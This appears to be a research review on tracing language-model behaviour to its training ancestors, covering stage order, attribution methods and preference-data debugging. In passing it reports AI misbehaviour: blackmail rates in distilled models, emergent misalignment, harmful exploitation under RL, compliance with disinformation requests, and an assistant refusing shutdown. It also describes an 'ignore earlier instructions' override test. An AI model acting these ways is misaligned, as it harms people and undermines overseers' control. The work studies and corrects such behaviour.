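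Qwen gave more weight to informativeness than Llama did, whichever dataset and training method the researchers used. The preference data also had an effect, since UltraFeedback led to more weight on informativeness than HH-RLHF did, and HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness.

The difference between Qwen and Llama didn't necessarily come from pretraining, because both models had already been through their developers' instruction tuning. Under DPO, φ approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama, but reinforcement learning with PPO largely erased this difference, bringing φ to about 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset.

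*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests pretraining more directly. It reports that changing what the training documents say about AI systems changes how well the resulting model behaves, and that post-training weakens this effect without removing it. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that the study didn't check whether the effect survives the reasoning training that frontier models go through. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base models' leanings, so pretraining can also influence a model later, when a reward model is used to train it.

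### Reinforcement learning that did change behaviour

Olmo 3's released checkpoints show that later training stages can affect safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct version after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
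| Instruct version after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning version after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning version after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the base model, which agrees with the Gemini result. But the instruct version's unsafe rate on AILuminate had doubled by the end of training. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The SFT and final checkpoints therefore differ little on that benchmark, and comparing only those two would miss both changes.

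The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, varied far more. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after general training, which presumably relied most on Qwen3 32B as a judge. The base model they all started from had a rate of 39.0%. Reinforcement learning can therefore change behaviour a lot without prior SFT, although these runs differed in their prompts as well as their rewards.

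An earlier stage can also leave a weakness that tests miss before reinforcement learning begins. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Qwen models of three sizes showed no difference in harmful exploitation at the start of reinforcement learning but differed substantially by the end. Sampling 100 responses from each model beforehand mostly failed to predict which would become more harmful. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had taken hold more deeply in some models than in others.

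### The same opinions in a different order

Liu and colleagues, who measured how opinions pass through schoolwork, also ran the most controlled experiments on the order of training stages. They took 100 of their party questions, reworded each in 25 ways, and built eleven versions of the dataset, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The share determined how often the Democratic answer was the one the model learned to give in SFT, the chosen answer in DPO, and the rewarded answer in GRPO.

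The researchers trained three base models using five sequences of these methods and repeated the experiment with groups divided by education and religion. They first kept the data balanced until the last stage and varied only that stage's mixture. They then measured how far the model exaggerated the imbalance. A model that scores 0.85 for agreement with Democrats after training on 70% Democratic answers, for example, has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. These are the averages over all models and groups:

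| Training sequence | Amplification |
|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 points |
| SFT only | 15.4 points |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 points |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points |

A plausible explanation for the last row is that DPO makes a model confident, so its responses to a prompt in GRPO mostly pick the same option, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. DPO doesn't need varied responses, which would explain why it still has a strong effect after GRPO. But the two three-stage sequences differ in more than their order, because the lopsided data went into GRPO in one and DPO in the other.

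The amplification held for reworded versions of questions in the training data. On new questions, the models usually leaned the same way as the data, but less strongly. Having the models reason before answering also removed most of the amplification.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a second stage could undo a leaning. The next table covers Llama 3.1 8B models that began with SFT on only one party's answers. It shows what share of the second stage's data had to come from the other party to change the leaning. "Neutral" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

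| Second stage | Republican start | Democratic start |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | neutral at 50%, reversed from 60% | neutral at 50%, reversed from 60% |
| DPO | neutral at 70%, reversed from 80% | reversed from 70% |
| GRPO | still Republican at 100% | neutral from 80%, never reversed |

Suppose developers train a model on two datasets, one of purely Republican answers and one of purely Democratic answers. If they use SFT for both, the model ends up agreeing with whichever dataset came last. If they use SFT for the first and GRPO for the second, the first has more influence. The resulting models range from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, even though a list of training datasets would be the same for all of them.

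GRPO probably failed to move the Republican model because that model almost never produced a Democratic answer to reward. Liu and colleagues didn't use a KL penalty, so that can't be the reason. Adding a third stage made the outcome harder to predict. When DPO and then GRPO followed SFT, 4 of the 11 starting Llama models couldn't return to equal agreement with any final mixture, and neither could 5 Qwen models and 8 OLMo models. With GRPO before DPO, this happened to 3 Llama models, 7 Qwen models and no OLMo models.

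These comparisons don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the learning rate, which was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. That difference could account for some of SFT's ability to overwrite an earlier leaning. The bias towards certain option numbers, which complicated the schoolwork results, is a concern here too.

The amount of training can matter even when the data and method stay the same. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, using checkpoints saved every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Two models fine-tuned on the same insecure code could therefore behave very differently if one developer had stopped training a little earlier.

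### Similar scores, different stability

Two models can also reach the same side by different routes and differ in how firmly they stay there. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of pushing a model towards the opposite party's answers:

- **Endorsement** adds a claim to the prompt that other people or researchers give the opposing answer.
- **Override** tells the model to ignore earlier instructions and pick that answer.
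- **Steering** adds a steering vector that pushes the model towards the opposing party's answers.
- **Halving** keeps only half of the weight changes from the final training stage.
- **Retraining** fine-tunes the model on 40 examples of opposing answers.

The flip rate is the share of answers that switch to the opposing group's majority answer, among the questions where the model originally matched its preferred group. All the Llama models below had two training stages and ended with a Democratic score above 0.6.

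| Leaning after the first stage | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Halving | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican (8 models) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral (15 models) | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic (20 models) | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |

Models that began neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. In the first stage they had learned contradictory answers to the same questions, which left them with little confidence in any option, and the second stage may not have fully corrected this. Models that began Republican hardly responded to prompts at all, so they would appear the most stable in a test that only used prompts to try to change their answers.

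Changing the weights suggested the opposite. The 59% for halving is partly due to the test's design, because the final stage made these models Democratic. Retraining is a fairer check, and it showed a smaller gap of 37% against 26%. The gap was much larger after three stages, when retraining flipped 83% of answers in models that had started Republican and 28% in models that had been Democratic from the start.

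Each group covers a range of final scores, so the models in different rows aren't perfectly matched. The Qwen and OLMo models showed the same broad pattern for every intervention except steering. A developer who fine-tunes an apparently Democratic model on a small dataset could therefore bring back a leaning it learned at an earlier stage.

### What an ordered record would predict

These experiments show that models with the same list of ingredients can be very different, so the list alone is too weak a record. A more useful record would also give the order of the stages, the method used in each, and the dose. The dose means the number of examples and passes through them, the learning rate and the strength of any KL penalty. A PROV graph can store all of this. For the running example, such a record would let us make predictions that we couldn't make from the list.

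| What the record shows | What to expect of M |
|---|---|
| T's answers all lean one way, and GRPO against R follows | M keeps T's leaning even if R prefers the other side |
| T's answers are mixed, and GRPO against R follows | R has varied responses to choose between and more influence on M |
| J's labels are for pairs whose responses take the same stance | DPO on those pairs leaves M's stance mostly unchanged |
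| a second teacher's answers come last, through SFT at a high learning rate | M follows the second teacher, but further fine-tuning may bring T's leaning back |

The first two rows would also help an investigator decide which source to examine first. If M favours one party and T's answers were one-sided, replacing T is more likely to change M than replacing R. If T's answers were mixed, R is the more likely source of the preference.

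These expectations are rough because they come mainly from small models and multiple-choice questions. They could also fail when reinforcement learning finds a behaviour that neither the data nor the starting model's answers revealed. In the study of harmful exploitation, a complete record of the three Qwen models' training stages would have shown that they had received safety training, but perhaps not how well it would hold.

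## How can an ancestor be shown to be a cause?

A record of M's training can help researchers choose which source to examine first, but they have to change that source to find out whether it mattered. Attribution therefore requires comparing training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training procedure as a function that takes a choice of data and returns a measurement of the finished model. The comparison works only if that function stays the same while the data changes.

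### What has to stay the same

Differences in prompts are easy to overlook when comparing teachers. If T and another teacher answer different prompts, either the answers or the prompts could explain a difference between their students. Google DeepMind kept the prompts fixed when it swapped Gemini's answers for Olmo's, so its result is evidence about the teachers.

Deleting T's answers also shortens the training run, which can itself change the result, so the fair comparison is a random deletion of the same size. When Rosser and Lee removed a random half of their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless chat, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9%, although the proportion of risky advice hardly changed.

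The order of the examples can also change the result, as it did in the one-weight model earlier. Random seeds can change it too, because they determine how training shuffles the data and samples the policy's rollouts. Conmy's three training runs on the same Gemma answers produced blackmail rates from 21% to 31%. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, then with k runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 5√(2/k). A 2-point difference would be twice its standard error with about 50 runs of each version.

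Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

(prediction − average result over seeds)² + variance of the result between seeds

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part, because the data didn't cause the variation between seeds.

One way to deal with randomness in training is to average over several seeds, as *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) does with five retraining runs in different data orders. This is the right approach for developers deciding whether to use T again. Another is to fix every seed and ask what this particular M would have been like with different data. This suits an investigation of a model that has already shipped, but the answer might not hold for another run of the same recipe.

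### The replacement is part of the claim

Training a model "without T" could mean deleting T's answers, having another teacher answer the same prompts, or skipping the stage altogether. In the Gemini experiments, deleting a small set of answers left the blackmail rate almost unchanged, while replacing them removed the behaviour.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage by skipping it:

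effect = result when the stage ran − result when its updates didn't happen

The later stages still run, but they start from different weights. This definition makes sense for an extra round of fine-tuning on a model that already works as an assistant, but it is less informative for a model's first SFT stage. Before SFT, only 14.5% of the responses from Rosser and Lee's Olmo model counted as usable assistant answers. A low rate of some behaviour in such a model may only mean that the model wasn't answering the question.

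A replacement teacher avoids that problem but has traits of its own. Suppose M shows the behaviour 22% of the time when T is the teacher, 20% with U and 5% with V. T's effect is 2 percentage points compared with U and 17 compared with V, and both figures are correct. A claim about T should therefore name the alternative, as in "using T rather than V raised the rate by 17 percentage points".

A report of an experiment that replaces the teacher T should state which later components the developers rebuilt. If they started the reward model R from the SFT checkpoint, a different teacher would have led to a different R. Keeping the old R isolates what T contributed through M's own weights, while retraining R measures T's whole effect. The provenance graph helps identify the affected components because it shows everything that derives from T.

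### Three answers from the same four runs

Suppose the developers choose a neutral replacement for T and another for R, train all four combinations, and measure how often each model shows the behaviour.

| | R replaced | R used |
|---|---|---|
| T replaced | 2% | 20% |
| T used | 20% | 22% |

Removing T from the full pipeline lowers the rate by 22 − 20 = 2 points. Adding T to the pipeline that has neither source raises it by 20 − 2 = 18 points. The results for R are the same.

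The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. Whichever of T and R is added first contributes 18 points, and the other then contributes 2, so each has a Shapley value of (18 + 2)/2 = 10 points. The two values add up to the 20-point difference between the pipeline with both sources and the one with neither.

| Calculation | T | R | Question it answers |
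|---|---|---|---|
| remove one | 2 | 2 | Would replacing this source alone fix M? |
| add one | 18 | 18 | Can this source produce the behaviour without the other? |
| Shapley value | 10 | 10 | How could the total be divided fairly between the sources? |

Someone repairing M needs the first row, which shows that replacing either source alone would achieve very little. Developers considering T for a new pipeline without R need the second row. The Shapley values could help divide the cost of a recall between two suppliers, but they don't predict the result of any single change, since no step between two of these pipelines changes the rate by 10 points.

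If the two effects had added up, the full pipeline would have had a rate of 2 + 18 + 18 = 38%. The actual rate of 22% shows that the sources largely duplicate each other, much as either of two teachers with the same answer could keep a training pair in a dataset without the other. Publishing all four rates is better than publishing any one summary of them.

The number of runs soon becomes a problem. For n components, removing each one in turn takes n + 1 runs, and so does adding each one alone. Exact Shapley values need a run for every combination, or 2ⁿ runs in total.

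| Components | Remove each one | Add each one | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 1,024 |

For the 409 ancestors that ModSleuth found for one version of Olmo 3, exact Shapley values would take more than 10¹²³ runs. Researchers can approximate them by sampling some of the possible orders in which components are added, but 20 orders of ten components could still take 182 runs. Each figure has to be multiplied by the number of seeds.

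### Estimating an effect without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what retraining would do from the finished model alone. Let θ be the model's weights, L the loss on a training example z, and f the measurement of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The influence of z is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term shows how the loss on z depends on the weights, and ∇f shows how the measurement depends on them. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the weights. With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about influence/N, and removing z changes it by about −influence/N.

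This estimate can be accurate for removing one example but poor for removing a large group, which is usually what removing a teacher involves. Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of ten targets, five of them 1 and five of them 0, so the weight is 0.5. If the loss is half the squared distance from the target and f is the weight itself, each target of 1 has an influence of 0.5. Removing one should therefore lower the weight by 0.05, to 0.45, which is close to the true result of 4/9, or about 0.44. Removing all five should lower it by 0.25, to 0.25, but the true result is 0, so the estimate is only half the true change.

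Language models add further difficulties. H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, and the formula assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point, which it normally hasn't. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation possible for models of up to 52 billion parameters with a series of approximations:

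- They replaced H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal so that it has an inverse.
- They treated each layer as independent of the others.
- Within a layer, they built the matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. They then corrected its eigenvalues. This method is called EK-FAC.

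For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two smaller ones have about 34 million between them.

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to look for pretraining text that influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science fiction scene about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. These are plausible sources, but the researchers warn that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. The functions instead approximate a small adjustment to the finished model that fits one example better while staying close to its current outputs and weights. The researchers also applied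 them only to pretrained models, although the assistant that gave the answer had been fine-tuned.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids most of these approximations by differentiating through every step of the training run. They removed random 1% subsets of the data, retrained the model on the rest, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Two older methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, for the same reason as in the one-weight example. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so some standard procedures need adjusting first.

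Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for many measurements by combining them, since one backward pass can cover any weighted sum. For traits, a single pass could cover the average log-probability of a partisan answer over a whole survey. It couldn't directly cover a blackmail rate, which depends on sampled actions and has no gradient.

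All these estimates describe small changes around the pipeline the developers used, so at best they approximate the first row of the Shapley comparison. They are also additive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, estimate a stage's effect without retraining by adding up separate estimates for its steps. In the four-run example, even a perfect estimate of 2 points for each source would predict that replacing both lowers the rate by 4 points, but the real drop is 20.

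### When the bad examples are known

Rosser and Lee's financial advice experiment allows a direct test, because they knew which 6,000 of the 12,000 examples were harmful. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
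| comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| trained probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the comparison of activations did, but removing the examples it chose had much less effect. Some risky examples evidently mattered more than others, so measuring the share of bad examples a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining without the examples it picks. The two methods that sound easiest, asking a judge to read the data and training a simple classifier on the model's activations, worked best. But neither did much better than random removal on most of the ordinary habits in Olmo 3's SFT data, where nobody had planted a source.

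### Attribution for preference data and reward models

With preference data, researchers can reverse a label as well as delete a pair. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, investigates a flaw that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. When asked to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, the model complied 95% of the time, but it refused when the request had no word limit. The SFT checkpoint refused both requests.

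For 150 prompts of this kind, the researchers calculated how the activations for the DPO model's answer differed from those for the SFT model's answer, then averaged these differences into one direction. They calculated the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. In the top pairs, the chosen response typically complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

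Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of about 378,000, and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. An LLM judge and a gradient-based method achieved smaller reductions, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Reversing the labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut the rate by 78%. GPT-4o had graded the responses, and its highest-scoring response became the chosen one, so its grading is an obvious possible cause of the flaw. But reversing a label also teaches the model to refuse, just as Olmo's answers taught Gemini not to blackmail, so the extra 15 points don't show how much of the flaw GPT-4o caused.

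Goodfire also tried to trace the behaviour to particular models. Twenty models had written the responses, and dropping every pair with a response from any of four suspected models cut the rate by 84%. However, four ranking methods each picked a different set of four. The drop is good evidence that the removed pairs contributed to the behaviour, but weak evidence that those four models were its main source. Dropping four models also removes a lot of data, so a fair test would compare the result with that of dropping other groups of models that wrote as many responses.

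In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues reversed 6.6% of the labels in a reward model's training set of 15,000 pairs to favour long responses, and 4.2% in another version to favour sycophantic ones. They then used influence functions to rank the pairs by how much each increased the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted examples. A random pair with a reversed label ranked above a random unaltered pair about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where chance is 50%.

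The method also found problems nobody had planted. When people checked the 100 most suspicious pairs in the original data, they judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. Reversing the labels of harmful pairs and retraining improved the reward model's accuracy, but Min and colleagues measured this on the same kind of trusted examples they had used to find the pairs. They also didn't train a policy with the corrected scores, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave. Using trusted examples from a different dataset reduced the 80% to 62%.

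It may be possible to predict some changes in a model's values before training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels compared activations for the two responses in each of Olmo 3's DPO pairs with directions that represent particular values. The predicted and actual changes in values had a rank correlation of 0.74, which is accurate enough to suggest which traits to test after DPO. However, the predictions are for the dataset as a whole, so they don't separate the influence of the models that wrote the responses from that of the rule that ranked them.

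### Why reinforcement learning is harder

SFT and DPO use a dataset that exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own examples, so changing one component changes everything the policy generates afterwards.

Suppose T's answers leave M's SFT checkpoint with a 10% chance of producing some behaviour, and U's answers would have left it with 1%. With eight responses per prompt, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

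1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% with T

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8% with U

R can reward the behaviour only when it appears, so replacing T would remove most of R's early opportunities to reward it. The stored rollouts can't show what would have happened instead, because U's student would have written different ones. Rescoring them with another reward model shows where the two reward models disagree about M's old responses, but it can't show how training would have gone, because a policy trained with the new scores would soon write different responses.

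Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, point out that standard attribution methods ignore this route, and that their errors may grow exponentially from one round of training to the next. Sampling a response also has no gradient, so a method like MAGIC can't simply differentiate through it. The researchers instead treat each round separately. Within a round, the responses are fixed, and a response's score is the sum over training steps of

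(gradient of the target) · (gradient of the training objective for that response)

The target can be the probability of a certain action or an estimate of future reward. A positive score means that training on the response moved the policy towards the target.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained to be less toxic. In each round, they discarded the responses with negative scores, which were about half. The model passed the results of standard training in less than half as many rounds, and total running time fell to about a quarter. The scores therefore contain useful information about which responses help. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A high score for one of M's rollouts doesn't show how M would have turned out without it, and doesn't measure T's role in making that rollout likely.

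For now, the reliable way to measure a reward model's or judge's effect is to repeat the whole reinforcement learning run with a different one. Comparing a student before and after training isn't enough, because some of the change may not come from the judge's preference. In Kim and Choi's experiments with judges that preferred sloths or lemurs, the drift that both students shared was up to 8.5 times as large as the effect of the judge's preference.

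### What the training data adds

An investigator who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can learn something about the fine-tuning data without seeing it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' activations on the first few tokens of random web text, then translates the difference into words. The researchers gave this information to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each fine-tuned model had learned. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

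One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The ten most likely tokens in the translated difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the training data contained only numbers. However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so the method might find much less in a model like M, whose training covered many subjects. The method also shows what a model learned without identifying its teacher. If T and U had both preferred cats, their students would probably look alike.

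An investigator who has the training data can change one source and train the model again. Ai2, the Allen Institute, says its published preference pairs let researchers find the examples behind a rise in harmful compliance and test ways of correcting them. The data also revealed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes the data as about 260,000 pairs, built by people who were trying to make the best models possible.

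### From a list of ancestors to a set of runs

Investigators choose the candidates for these experiments from the model's lineage. An investigator who finds an odd trait in M has reason to replace T and R before any other model only because they are in M's lineage. The investigator can then test those candidates for the trait, estimate their influence where the data allows, and use full retraining only for the few that remain.

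The graph can also suggest which candidates to replace together. In the four-run example, someone who replaced T and R one at a time would find an effect of 2 points for each and might rule out both. If the record shows that T and R descend from the same model family, they are more likely to share a trait and duplicate each other's effect. Olmo 3 has a pair like this, because QwQ-32B wrote many of its training answers and Qwen3 32B graded some of its rollouts. Replacing both at once takes one extra run and would reveal an effect that the separate tests miss.

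An ancestor missing from the record stays in place in every run. If an undisclosed judge also encouraged the behaviour, its effect could be part of the 2% that remains when both T and R are removed, or it could be why either one alone is enough to raise the rate to 20%.
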